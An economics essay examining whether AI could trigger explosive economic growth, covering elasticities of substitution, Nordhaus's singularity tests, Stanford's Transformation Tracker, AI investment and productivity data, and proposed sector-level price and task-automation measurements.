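If AI makes some inputs extremely cheap, firms will have a similar reason to redesign their work around them. Bontadini and colleagues use retailing to show how tasks can be recombined. An online shop has no till, so it does not need a faster till assistant. They accept that their estimates cannot capture such changes and that AI could push the true elasticities above one.

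A rise in σ could add a lot to growth. Suppose again that machines are infinitely productive at 95 per cent of the work and that workers stay in their current tasks. At σ = 0.2 between tasks, output can reach at most 2.1 times its original level. If redesign gradually raised σ to 0.5 over 30 years, with the original cost shares as the starting point, the ceiling would rise to 20 times the original level, which alone would allow growth of nearly 8 per cent a year.

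The same reasoning counts against a very fast take-off. If AI became abundant within five years, firms would have to use it with roughly their existing products, buildings and routines, so the low short-run elasticities would apply. In the example of free cognitive work, where a third of costs fall to zero and workers stay in place, output would rise by about 11 per cent if σ between tasks were 0.21 and by 23 per cent if it were 0.34. Those who expect explosive growth within a few years cannot also rely on several decades of redesign, unless AI speeds up the redesign. It might do so for software and paperwork, but rebuilding factories and hospitals would take longer.

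### Inputs that stay essential

A rise in σ over time may weaken the bottleneck without ever taking σ above one. In Oberfield and Raval's model, higher wages also change the direction of research. If the elasticity between capital and labour is below one before technology responds, it lies between that value and one afterwards, so the two remain complements. When labour becomes scarce and its share of costs rises, inventors respond in a way that reduces the rise but does not reverse it.

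This is a property of one model, in which innovations make machines or workers more useful, and it does not cover a technology that learns to do the remaining human tasks. There is also long-run evidence, since the near-zero estimate for manufacturing and services value added covers 1947 to 2010, when American firms redesigned nearly everything they made. If time alone turned complements into substitutes, that estimate should have been much higher. In the meta-analysis, estimates of the capital–labour elasticity have risen by only about 0.004 a year, and Gechert and colleagues calculate that at this pace they would take about 175 years to be consistent with a value of one.

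Whether an input stays essential depends partly on how broadly one defines it. Germany could replace Russian gas with Norwegian gas fairly easily. Replacing gas with other fuels was harder, and its factories could never have run without energy. Similarly, a hospital can reorganise its wards over a decade so that nurses spend less time on records and more with patients, but it may never find a substitute for a person at the bedside.

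## Economy-wide signs of a take-off

Estimates of σ describe how easily firms and consumers have substituted in the past, whereas national statistics might show that machines are already making growth less dependent on labour. In 2015, Nordhaus proposed a list of signs to look for, and a group at Stanford University has graded a similar list every month since June 2026.

### Nordhaus's model of production

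Nordhaus's signs of a take-off come from a simulated model of production, separate from his test of consumer spending. The simulation assumes a constant workforce, machines that improve by 10 per cent a year, and an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 1.25 between labour and information capital.

The pace of innovation never changes in this economy. Growth accelerates because capital's share of income rises, so the same 10 per cent improvement affects more and more of the economy. A simplified version shows how. Suppose that firms add machines as fast as output grows, and let s be capital's share of income. Then

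growth of output = 10% × s/(1 − s)

growth of s = 10% × (σ − 1)/σ

At σ = 1.25, s grows by 2 per cent a year. If it starts at 25 per cent, the economy develops like this:

| Years | Capital share | Growth of output | Growth of wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 3.3% | 2.7% |
| 35 | 50% | 10% | 8% |
| 49 | 67% | 20% | 16% |
| 55 | 75% | 30% | 24% |

In the model, capital's share of income reaches 100 per cent after about 70 years, when output becomes infinite. In a real economy, firms need time to build machines, which would delay the acceleration. Wages grow at 1/σ, or 80 per cent, of the growth rate of output, so workers get much richer even as their share of income falls to zero.

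If σ were 0.8, the capital share would shrink by 2.5 per cent a year instead, and growth would fade even though machines improved just as fast.

### Six tests for an approaching singularity

Nordhaus derived six predictions from the model and compared them with American data. *Are we approaching the singularity?*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, summarises the results:

| What should happen before a take-off | What Nordhaus found |
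|---|---|
| Productivity growth speeds up | It was slowing |
| Capital's share of income rises towards 100% | It was rising by about half a percentage point a year |
| Capital goods become much cheaper | Apart from computers, their prices were falling slowly |
| The capital stock grows faster than output | It was growing slightly slower than output |
| Information capital becomes most of the capital stock | Its share was rising, but would need over 100 years |
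| Wage growth speeds up | It was slowing |

Only the capital share and the share of information capital were moving towards a take-off, and on either trend, growth of 20 per cent a year was at least a century away. Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was not near. *Failed Singularity Model*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, adds that the model requires a higher σ than the best estimates support.

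The estimate of a century is the weaker part of this argument, because it assumes that slow trends will continue, while the model predicts that they will speed up. In the simplified version above, the capital share rises by half a percentage point a year when it is 25 per cent, and by 1.5 points a year when it is 75 per cent. A rise of half a point a year is therefore about what the model predicts early on. The slowdown in productivity is harder to explain in this way.

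One participant in the forum discussion objected that Nordhaus had used a small amount of fairly short-term data and an opinionated model, but still thought that the slowdown made an early singularity less likely. Periods of acceleration and stagnation tend to persist, which might delay a singularity by 20 to 40 years or more.

The tests also cover only one route to a take-off, in which σ is above one from the start. Farboodi and colleagues get explosive growth with σ below one, because machines keep taking over new tasks. None of the six tests directly measures how fast machines are taking over tasks.

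According to the Stanford group, the 2021 version of Nordhaus's paper has a slightly different list. It replaces the price of capital goods and the growth of wages with the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour, and with productivity growth that standard economic accounts miss.

### The Transformation Tracker

The Stanford group publishes its grades in the Transformation Tracker, which Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026) describes. It defines transformation as a change at least as significant as the Industrial Revolution, but much faster. Three of the tracker's 12 indicators come from Nordhaus's 2021 list: productivity growth, the capital share and the share of information capital. These were the grades on 1 July 2026:

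| Evidence of transformation | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Strong | Capital's share of income; software and research as a share of business assets |
| Mild | Real interest rates; computing and communications equipment as a share of all equipment; software as a share of software and research; growth in electricity generation |
| Neutral | Growth in output, TFP, labour productivity and energy use; two measures of capital's share along supply chains |

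Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) found no decisive evidence of transformation. In May, the lab graded two indicators strong, three mild and seven neutral. Real interest rates (interest rates after inflation) had been neutral when the lab launched the tracker. In November, the lab still reported no decisive evidence.

To grade an indicator, the lab fits a straight-line trend to data up to 2019, usually starting in 1997, and measures how far the indicator tends to stray from that line and for how long. It then simulates many histories in which the trend stopped in 2010 and only these ordinary fluctuations continued. The grade depends on where the latest one-year average falls among the simulated values. An average in the top 5 per cent counts as strong evidence, and one in the next 15 per cent as mild. An average in the bottom 20 per cent counts as contradictory,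 and anything in between is neutral.

An indicator can therefore get a strong grade by continuing an old trend. Suppose a share was rising by 0.3 percentage points a year before 2010 and has kept rising at that rate. By 2026 it is almost 5 points above its 2010 level, which may be enough for a strong grade even though its path hasn't changed. The lab chose this rule because it regards the persistence of a trend as evidence. But the lab describes both of the series that got strong grades as continuing a historical upward trend, so the grades provide little evidence about whether AI has changed anything since ChatGPT appeared in 2022.

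If none of the 12 indicators had really moved since 2010, chance alone would produce an average of 0.6 strong grades, 1.8 mild ones and 2.4 contradictory ones. The actual result was two strong grades, four mild ones and no contradictory ones. This somewhat favours transformation, but three of the six positive grades concern software or computing equipment, so they are not independent.

The lab left out the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour because timely, consistent estimates are hard to maintain and interpret. That seems right, because estimates from production data vary widely with method and time horizon. But without it, the tracker follows only the expected consequences of easy substitution.

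The lab also left out the ratio of capital to output, since it is unclear which way the ratio should move. It might rise at first, if firms build many data centres before automation raises output much, and fall later, if each machine produces far more. Nordhaus's finding that the ratio was falling is therefore weaker evidence against a take-off than it seemed. The lab hopes to add unmeasured productivity growth once it has a regular source of data.

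### Following a dollar down the supply chain

The two supply-chain measures, which the lab calls network-adjusted private capital shares, come closest to testing whether machines can make more machines without people. They measure how much of each dollar spent on a product goes to owners of capital rather than to workers, counting every supplier along the way.

Suppose a robot maker pays 30 cents of each dollar of sales to the owners of its equipment, 20 cents to its workers and 50 cents to suppliers. If 60 per cent of what the suppliers receive ultimately goes to owners of capital, the robot maker's network-adjusted capital share is 60 per cent. If it then replaced all its workers with machines, the share would rise only to 80 per cent, because its suppliers would still pay people to mine metals and drive lorries. A share of 100 per cent would mean that more robots could be made with no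 paid labour anywhere in the supply chain.

Capital's share of income in electronics manufacturing is flat or slightly falling. The highest capital share in any sector is also flat, and below its peak from earlier this century. The growth models with the fastest take-offs depend on machines reproducing cheaply, so these shares are better evidence that no take-off has begun than the unchanged growth of total output. The measure is imperfect because a dominant chip designer's profits count as income from capital even if its factories are no more automated than before. But such profits would raise the share, which makes it harder to explain why it has stayed flat.

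### What investment implies about expected growth

These indicators describe the recent past, whereas investment depends on what firms expect. In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter (2026) try to estimate how much growth would justify the money going into AI. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle together spent $155 billion on buildings and equipment in 2022 and $381 billion in 2025, and are forecast to spend about $755 billion in 2026. Their spending would then have risen from 0.6 per cent of American GDP in 2022 to 2.4 per cent in 2026, although some of it is abroad. The telecommunications boom of the late 1990s peaked at about 1.5 per cent.

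In Wachter and Wachter's model, the amount of capital that AI firms want is proportional to the AI sector's productivity. Assuming that the last dollar invested just breaks even, they calculate that the sector's productivity would have to rise by a factor of about 2.7 to justify the spending projected up to 2027. That rise would add 5 percentage points to GDP by 2030, far more than the roughly 0.7 per cent that the economist Daron Acemoglu estimates AI will add to TFP over ten years.

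Wachter and Wachter then allow for further jumps of the same size, with a 50 per cent chance of one in each of two years. In their most extreme scenario, the extra growth by 2030 is 58 points in the paper's abstract and about 40 in its introduction. Spread over four years, that would be 9 to 12 per cent a year on top of ordinary growth.

The 2.7-fold jump depends on a 2027 spending figure of $1.09 trillion, which Wachter and Wachter estimated themselves because no firm had issued formal guidance for that year. They also treat dollars spent as a measure of equipment bought. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) find in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper, that prices of data-centre inputs such as memory chips have risen, so part of the increase in spending reflects higher prices. Firms may also be wrong about future profits, or may be investing to avoid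 losing customers to each other, in which case one firm's expected profit is another's loss.

Wachter and Wachter's model has no explicit elasticity between AI and the rest of the economy. They acknowledge that the two may be complements, but represent this only through uncertainty about whether further jumps will come. In their scenarios, AI's share of the economy still reaches 8 to 39 per cent by 2030. If AI is getting cheaper, its share can grow that much only if σ is above one or AI takes over many new tasks. The firms are in effect betting on one of these happening.

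The study also suggests that real interest rates are a poor early warning of a take-off. People who expect to be much richer have less reason to save, which pushes rates up. But when growth is both high and very uncertain, people also want safe assets, which holds safe interest rates down. Under Wachter and Wachter's assumptions, safe rates rise by only about half a percentage point, while the extra return that investors demand for holding shares rises by about three points.

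### Productivity since 2019

American productivity growth has picked up but is still far below the pace of a take-off. Output per hour in businesses outside farming rose by 2.1 per cent in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) reports that it grew at an annual rate of 3.6 per cent in the third quarter alone. Since the end of 2019 it has grown by 2.2 per cent a year, compared with 1.5 per cent between 2007 and 2019.

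The 0.7-percentage-point improvement is larger than the total acceleration that the slow version of Jones and Tonetti's model predicts by 2075. Ordinary swings in productivity growth can therefore hide a gradual take-off for decades, or look like the start of one.

Revisions add to the difficulty. In March 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics raised its figure for productivity growth since 2019 from 2.0 to 2.2 per cent, mainly because people had worked fewer hours than it had estimated. The revision accounts for more than a quarter of the improvement.

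Economists disagree about how much of the pickup is due to AI. Carollo and colleagues think AI's effect on total productivity has been small so far, and that the pickup probably reflects causes that predate generative AI. Most firms still use AI lightly or not at all.

Erik Brynjolfsson, who directs the Stanford lab, is more optimistic. The Decoder's *Stanford's Brynjolfsson sees AI boosting US productivity* reports that he put productivity growth in 2025 at about 2.7 per cent, almost double the average of the previous decade. He thinks firms spent years reorganising around AI, which held down measured productivity, and are now starting to benefit. Yet his lab's tracker lists labour productivity as neutral, with no break from recent levels.

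The Decoder also objects that spending on AI infrastructure could account for much of the GDP growth that Brynjolfsson cites. Wachter and Wachter put AI investment at about one-fifth of the 2.2 per cent growth in the year to the end of 2025, or roughly 0.4 percentage points. Building a data centre adds to GDP even if no one later uses it productively.

### What totals cannot separate

The capital share is the most prominent of the tracker's strong indicators, and other data are consistent with it. Labour's share of output in American business fell to 53.0 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, according to The Tribune, the lowest since the series began in 1947. But economists have proposed several explanations unrelated to AI, including higher profit margins at dominant firms, weaker unions and the move of factory work abroad. National accounts usually classify all non-labour income as capital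 income, so they do not separate monopoly profits from the returns on robots.

A rising capital share is also compatible with a permanent bottleneck, as the formula for income shares under continuing automation shows. Suppose that σ between tasks is 0.5, people do half of all tasks, and capital receives 40 per cent of income. The amount of machine work per worker grows by 10 per cent a year, and machines take over 5 per cent of the remaining human tasks each year. Automation continues indefinitely in one economy but stops after 45 years in another, when people have 5 per cent of all tasks left.

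| Years | Capital share if automation continues | Capital share if 5% of tasks always need people |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 40% |
| 20 | 68% | 68% |
| 40 | 76% | 76% |
| 60 | 80% | 44% |
| 80 | 82% | 11% |

For 45 years the capital share is identical in the two economies, and a tracker would rate it as strong evidence of transformation in both. The Baumol effect begins to push the share down only after that. Growth rates are no more informative early on, since they are almost the same in both economies for 75 years in the slow version of Jones and Tonetti's model.

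Totals can also hide large changes in small parts of the economy. Using payroll records from a sample of 25,000 American firms, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab found that employment in the occupations most exposed to AI had grown by 1.1 per cent a year since November 2022, compared with 2.0 per cent in the least exposed. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment shrank by 3.8 per cent a year in the most exposed occupations and grew by 2.0 per cent in the least exposed. These young workers made up only 7.4 per cent of the sample, so changes in their employment had little effect on the total.

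## Sectoral tests that could tell the models apart

The rival models predict similar growth in total output for a long time, but their predictions for individual sectors soon diverge. Coey points out that in Jones and Tonetti's model, a growth explosion might become detectable only after 2100. Prices in a few sectors have already fallen by more than half within a few years, and how buyers respond is evidence about σ.

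### What each model predicts

The table compares three possibilities. In the first, cheap and scarce things are complements and some tasks always need people. In the second, they are complements but machines can eventually do every task. In the third, they are substitutes (σ is above one).

| | Complements, some tasks always need people | Complements, machines reach every task | Substitutes |
|---|---|---|---|
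| **Sectors that AI makes cheap** | | | |
| Relative price | Falls | Falls | Falls |
| Share of spending | Falls | Falls in each sector, while more sectors become cheap | Rises |
| Employment | Falls | Falls | Rises, unless machines replace most of the labour |
| **Sectors that resist** | | | |
| Relative price | Keeps rising | Rises, then falls once machines take over | Keeps rising |
| Share of spending | Keeps rising | Rises, then falls | Falls |
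| Employment | Rises | Rises, then falls | Falls |
| **Whole economy** | | | |
| Wages | Eventually rise at least as fast as output | Rise, then may stagnate | Rise more slowly than output |
| Remaining human tasks automated each year | Few, and eventually none | About 20% or more in a fast take-off | Can be few |

Falling prices for AI services don't help tell the three models apart, because all three predict them. Spending shares distinguish the model in the last column from the first two. Those two look alike until machines enter the sectors that resist automation, so telling them apart also requires counting the tasks that machines take over.

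In Restrepo's model, if people keep only supplementary work, the sectors that resist automation can lose share of spending even though they are never automated. In the spending data, that would look like the last column.

### A sector whose price falls by 95 per cent

Suppose a sector receives 2 per cent of spending and its price relative to everything else falls by 26 per cent a year, or 95 per cent over a decade. The annual fall is 0.3 in logs, so by the share rule the log ratio of the sector's spending to all other spending changes by (σ − 1) × 0.3 each year.

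Over ten years, the ratio falls to e^(−1.5), or 0.22, times its initial value if σ = 0.5, and rises to e^(0.75), or 2.1, times that value if σ = 1.25. The last two columns of the table show employment in the sector if AI reduces labour per unit of output by 95 or 99 per cent.

| σ | Share of spending after ten years | Quantity bought, relative to other things | Jobs, 95% less labour per unit | Jobs, 99% less labour per unit |
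|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.45% | 4.5-fold | −78% | −96% |
| 0.8 | 1.1% | 11-fold | −45% | −89% |
| 1 | 2% | 20-fold | No change | −80% |
| 1.25 | 4.1% | 43-fold | +113% | −57% |

A ninefold difference in the final share should be easy to see. Employment is much less informative, because most of the jobs can disappear even when σ is well above one. Studies that report only job losses cannot distinguish between the models.

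### Sectors with large price falls

The best price records are for AI itself. Sellers charge software developers by the token, a fragment of text about three-quarters of a word long. In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) find that the lowest price for a model as capable as GPT-4 fell about 1,000-fold in two years. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, estimates that token prices fell about 600-fold between 2020 and 2026. Prices halved every 1.1 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-tier models, but showed almost no trend for flagship models.

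Tokens are an input, however, and a test of consumer demand needs the prices of finished services. Translation is a good candidate. The Financial Times article *How AI has de-skilled translation* cites a subtitle translator who said that a large agency had paid $5 per minute of video, but cut the rate to $1.50 when it switched to having people correct machine translations. Another translator said that agencies in her field had cut their rates per word by about half. These are individual accounts of what agencies pay translators. If the agencies kept the savings, the lower rates gave their clients no reason to buy more.

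*Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026), based on interviews with 30 Bangladeshi freelancers, identifies the same gap in the evidence. When workers and clients use the same AI tools, the price becomes based on the shorter working time. The study therefore recommends that researchers examine what clients pay as well as how fast people work.

Freelance writing and illustration are other candidates. According to *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025), Demirci and colleagues found that postings for automatable writing and coding jobs fell 21 per cent compared with more manual jobs, and those for image creation fell 17 per cent. A study reviewed in *AI and jobs* found that after ChatGPT's release, freelancers in exposed writing occupations got 2 per cent fewer jobs a month and earned 5 per cent less, so their pay per job fell about 3 per cent.

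These figures show clients replacing human writers with software, but not whether clients now spend more or less on writing overall, which is what σ between goods describes. A client who cancels a $200 article and pays $20 a month for a chatbot, for example, has moved spending within the category.

Customer support may be easier to measure, because some sellers already charge for a finished piece of work. Bontadini and colleagues cite Salesforce's Agentforce, which costs a fixed amount per completed conversation. A study could compare that price with the cost of a conversation handled by a person, provided it counted only problems that stayed solved.

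Software is the largest of these sectors but has the weakest price data. The official US price index relies on input costs and on comparisons of the same product over time, so it can miss much of the improvement from AI. Bontadini and colleagues suggest tracking the price of Microsoft 365 with and without its AI add-on. This would record changes in the premium for AI but not improvements in what the add-on can do.

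A study should choose its sectors by how exposed they were to AI in 2022, before ChatGPT was released. Choosing them later, by how far their prices fell, would favour well-known successes. The comparison group should contain sectors that resist automation, such as childcare, elderly care, building repairs and hairdressing.

### Price changes that buyers did not cause

A fall in price shows how buyers respond only if something other than demand caused it. If translation became cheap because fewer people wanted it, translation's share of spending would fall whatever the value of σ.

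Demirer and colleagues deal with this problem by comparing companies that sell access to the same open-source model on OpenRouter, an online marketplace. Because the model is identical, a difference in price cannot reflect a difference in intelligence. They use 32,539 daily observations and adjust for speed, delay and the length of text each seller accepts.

The controls make a large difference. A simple comparison suggests that a 1 per cent lower price raises usage by 0.55 per cent. Comparing only sellers of the same model raises the figure to 1.08 per cent. The figure is 1.11 per cent in the preferred version, which also allows for lasting differences between sellers and for daily changes in each model's popularity.

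The 1.11 figure is not an estimate of σ, because much of the extra usage comes from customers switching between sellers of an identical product. OpenRouter also sends some requests to cheaper sellers automatically. The response of the whole market must therefore be smaller. Demirer and colleagues conclude that total spending on tokens probably does not rise in the short run when prices fall, but they draw no conclusion about the long run because firms take time to find uses for AI.

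*State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens on the same marketplace, also finds inelastic demand overall. But it reports that total use rose sharply for some fast and very cheap models, as developers built them into many more products.

New competitors also create useful price changes. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, it charged $1.37 per million tokens, compared with $45 for GPT-4 at its launch. Bontadini and colleagues exclude R1 from their price trend because they regard its price as a strategy for entering the market. For the same reason, R1's launch is a good opportunity to study how demand responds to price.

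For finished services, researchers could use differences in when machines became good enough. Machine translation improved earlier for some language pairs than for others, partly because more text was available for training. If the price of Spanish–English translation fell three years before that of Estonian–English, researchers could use the second pair as a comparison for the first. American states could provide a similar test in medicine if some allowed software to renew prescriptions while their neighbours still required a doctor.

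### Income effects and waiting time

Rising income distorts estimates of σ much less here than in historical data, because prices change much faster relative to income. When incomes and relative prices both change by 2 per cent a year, ignoring an income effect of d = 0.5 distorts the estimate by 0.5. If the price falls by 30 per cent a year and income growth stays the same, the distortion is only 0.03.

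The distortion would return in a take-off. If incomes grew by 20 per cent a year, it would be about 0.33 even for a sector whose price falls by 30 per cent a year. It is larger for sectors that resist automation, because their prices change slowly. Researchers can estimate the income effect separately by comparing richer and poorer households that face the same prices, and then subtract it.

Large price changes also reduce the time needed to estimate σ. Suppose that fashion and other random influences typically move a sector's relative spending by 10 per cent a year. If its price falls by 30 per cent a year, the standard error of σ after two years is about 0.24, enough to distinguish 0.5 from 1.25. Reducing the error to 0.1 takes 11 years with one sector, or about one year with ten independent sectors. If the price changed by only 2 per cent a year, reaching the same error with one sector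 would take 2,500 years.

The slow response of buyers is a harder problem. Suppose σ is 1.25 in the long run, but buyers take three and a half years to make half of any adjustment. The share of the sector that starts with 2 per cent of spending would then fall for eight years, to 0.8 per cent, before growing. It would return to 2 per cent only after about 25 years.

A researcher who compared the first three years with the starting point would estimate σ at 0.3. After ten years, the same method would give 0.7, still incorrectly below one. Using only the change between the ninth and tenth years would give 1.06.

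Researchers should therefore publish estimates for each time horizon and check whether they keep rising. The early estimates would still help them judge whether growth could explode within a few years, since buyers would then have no more time to adjust than the early estimates cover. Researchers probably won't be able to judge the long run until the mid-2030s.

### Counting tasks and costs inside firms

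Spending shares measure σ between goods, but measuring σ between tasks requires data from inside firms. Translation shows why the difference matters. The Financial Times columnist interviewed translators for a book, and they said that checking a machine's work thoroughly is mentally demanding because they have to read both the original and the machine's version. If drafting took 70 per cent of a translator's time and checking took 30 per cent, reducing the drafting time to zero could make the translator at most 3.3 times as fast, however many translations clients wanted.

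A study of tasks would follow firms that adopted AI at different times and record the cost of each step before and after adoption. If drafting becomes cheap and checking takes a growing share of the cost, drafting and checking are complements. Invoices would be better evidence of what firms pay for AI than official figures for capital income, because official statistics count much cloud spending as purchases of services.

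Benjamin Jones proposes similar measurements for each field of research: the share of tasks that AI performs, how productive it is at them, and how severe the bottlenecks are. These would make it possible to link results on AI benchmarks to progress in, say, cancer treatment.

Counting the tasks that machines take over could distinguish a temporary bottleneck from a permanent one much sooner than spending data could. Suppose researchers listed 1,000 tasks that people did in 2026, weighted by cost, and checked the list two years later. At the historical rate for American private business, 1.7 per cent a year, machines would have taken over 34 of them. The number would be 82 at the computer sector's rate of 4.2 per cent, and 376 at 21 per cent, the rate needed for growth of 30 per cent a year at σ = 0.3.

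The list of tasks has to stay fixed. In *The Economics of Transformative AI*, Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal (2024) note that machines have probably taken over more than 80 per cent of the tasks that people did in 1800. Observers should also visit workplaces and record what machines actually do, because a successful demonstration doesn't show that any firm has stopped paying a person to do the task.

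Researchers should report the results separately for physical work, work that customers want a person to do, and work that the law reserves for people, because a high average rate of automation could come entirely from office work. Automation could also slow when few tasks remain, as in Farboodi and colleagues' simulation, so a high rate in the first few years would be weak evidence of how fast the last tasks will be automated.

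Brynjolfsson and colleagues proposed most of these measurements in a 2024 draft. They suggested tracking how easily AI and robots can replace labour in each job category, how easily consumers substitute between the resulting products, and what percentage of tasks in each occupation machines can take over. They also listed wages by occupation and employment by sector. *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI*, the version the NBER released in September 2025, groups the research into nine "Grand Challenges". According to Wladawsky-Berger (2025), its questions include how to detect a growth explosion early, what the main bottlenecks will be, and what happens if AI advances faster than the things it depends on.

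*Explosive growth from substitution*, a LessWrong essay, argues that the Industrial Revolution's take-off could have come from technology that let producers substitute other inputs for land, even without other productivity growth. For AI, the equivalent would be substituting other inputs for labour. The essay calls labour's share of the cost of AI's own supply chain the most uncertain quantity, which suggests measuring it is another priority. The Stanford tracker already follows a similar measure for electronics, but AI's supply chain also includes power stations, construction and model development.

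### Quality, free goods and new goods

AI products change so quickly that economists can disagree about whether their prices have fallen. Demirer and colleagues find that the average price paid per token stayed roughly constant in 2025 because customers kept moving to better models. In Bontadini and colleagues' data, the posted prices of leading models fell by 24.5 per cent a year, or 38.5 per cent after adjusting for capability. The adjusted figure is provisional, because the method they describe, dividing price by a capability score, would give a fall of only about 30 per cent.

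The choice of price has a large effect on σ. Menlo Ventures, an investment firm cited by Demirer and colleagues, estimates that businesses' spending on direct access to AI models rose from $3.5 billion a year to $8.4 billion during the first half of 2025. Combining that growth with the different price trends gives the following results:

| Measure of price | Fall per year | Implied σ |
|---|---|---|
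| Posted price of leading models | 24.5% | 7.2 |
| Capability-adjusted price of leading models | 38.5% | 4.6 |
| Cheapest model as capable as GPT-4 | 97% | 1.5 |

None of these is a credible estimate. They mostly reflect a new product spreading to people who had not used it before, as does the 5.6 that Nordhaus's data imply for internet access. Grouping AI services with the things they replace, such as translation agencies and call centres, would remove part of this effect. Some new products replace nothing in particular, and a study would do better to report them separately.

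Errors in measuring quality affect estimates of σ's exact value more than they affect the conclusion about whether it is above or below one. Suppose the price of subtitles falls from $5 to $1.50 a minute and clients buy twice as many minutes. Spending falls by 40 per cent, which implies a σ of 0.58. If clients consider the new subtitles only 60 per cent as good, the quality-adjusted price has fallen by 50 per cent rather than 70 per cent, and σ is 0.26. Both values are below one because spending fell along with the price. An error in measuring quality can reverse that conclusion only if it is so large that the quality-adjusted price actually rose.

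Such a mistake is possible in translation. The Institute of Translation and Interpreting (ITI, 2026) says that lower-quality corrected machine output is pushing out customised translation. It fears a "market for lemons", in which customers who cannot judge quality choose by price until good work disappears. Reliable legal translation might then be harder to buy, even though the average price per word had fallen.

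Free goods are a bigger problem for the test. A traveller who used to buy a phrasebook and now uses a free translation app spends nothing on translation but may translate a hundred times as much. Translation's share of spending falls to zero, as if σ were low, even though demand responded strongly. Researchers need to measure quantities, such as words translated or questions answered, as well as spending.

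Researchers could also ask people how much money they would accept to give up a service for a month. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's GDP-B project uses such questions to value goods that GDP misses, and the lab plans to add the results to its tracker. The answers would show what free AI services are worth to people, but a separate study would have to estimate how demand changes with price.

### How narrowly to define a sector

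The same event can give a σ above or below one, depending on where a researcher draws the boundary of a sector. Suppose that clients spend $90 on human translation for every $10 they spend on machine translation. The elasticity of substitution between the two is 3, while the elasticity between translation as a whole and everything else is 0.5. The price of machine translation then falls:

| Total fall in the price of machine translation | Spending on machines | Spending on people | Total |
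|---|---|---|---|
| None | $10 | $90 | $100 |
| 20% | $15 | $84 | $99 |
| 90% | $50 | $5 | $55 |
| 99% | $18 | Almost nothing | $18 |

After the 90 per cent fall in price, a study of machine translation alone would find that spending on it had grown fivefold, and would estimate σ at 1.7. A study of all translation would find that the average price had fallen by 70 per cent and spending by 45 per cent, and would estimate σ at 0.5. Each estimate would be correct for its own definition. The narrow estimate shows how quickly machines displace translators, while the broad one shows how far cheap translation can make up for a shortage of something else, such as nursing.

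The most useful comparison for studying take-off is therefore between everything that AI makes cheap and everything that it doesn't. Narrower studies are still useful because they provide more price changes to learn from, but researchers should combine their results into broader groups before using them in a growth model.

The table also shows how σ can change as prices fall further. For machine translation alone, the estimate is 2.7 for the first 20 per cent fall but only 0.55 for the later step from a 90 per cent fall to a 99 per cent fall, because by then clients have almost no human translation left to replace. Spending on machine translation peaks and then declines, whereas extrapolating from the first step would lead one to expect it to take over a large part of the budget.

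The opposite can happen if very low prices create new uses, as *State of AI* reports for some cheap models. People translate contracts and novels at $1 a page, but at a hundredth of a cent they may translate every message in a group chat. Data from a 20 per cent price fall show neither possibility, so the sectors most worth studying are those whose prices have already fallen by 90 per cent or more, even if their data are poor.

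### From the results to a forecast

If broadly defined sectors gain share as they become cheaper, even after allowing for income, and tasks inside firms also turn out to be good substitutes, the main reason to expect a slow take-off would be gone. Growth would still depend on how much of the economy had become cheap. A sector with 2 per cent of spending, a σ of 1.25 and prices falling 30 per cent a year would add 0.6 percentage points to annual growth at first and 1.2 points after a decade, and would take 52 years to reach half of all spending. If the cheap sectors started with 30 per cent of spending, they would add 9 points at first and 14 points after a decade.

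If consumers substitute easily between goods but the tasks needed to make each good are strong complements, the bottleneck remains. Buyers can switch from restaurants to software, but that helps little if software companies also depend on work that only people can do.

A low σ for both goods and tasks would confirm half of the argument for slow growth. The other half depends on how fast machines take over tasks. If only 1 or 2 per cent of the remaining human tasks are automated each year, even in office work, growth should stay close to the slow version of Jones and Tonetti's model. If 20 per cent or more are automated each year in every group, including care and construction, a take-off is possible, even though the Baumol effect would be visible throughout as each sector became cheap and lost share of spending.

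A mixed result seems at least as likely, with rapid automation of office work and slow automation of care, teaching and repairs. Growth would then depend mostly on the size of the sectors that resist automation. At σ = 0.5 and with workers free to move, the economy could grow at most 71-fold under the narrow list of resisting sectors and ninefold under the broad one. Reaching either limit within 20 years would be a take-off, with growth of about 24 or 12 per cent a year respectively, but slow growth would follow.

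Sectors that resist automation might also lose share of spending while people still do all their work. If free services and cuts in public budgets didn't explain the fall, economists would have reason to treat that work as supplementary, as Restrepo does, and to stop counting it as a limit on growth. A fall in elderly care's share would be the strongest evidence, since an ageing population should push it up.
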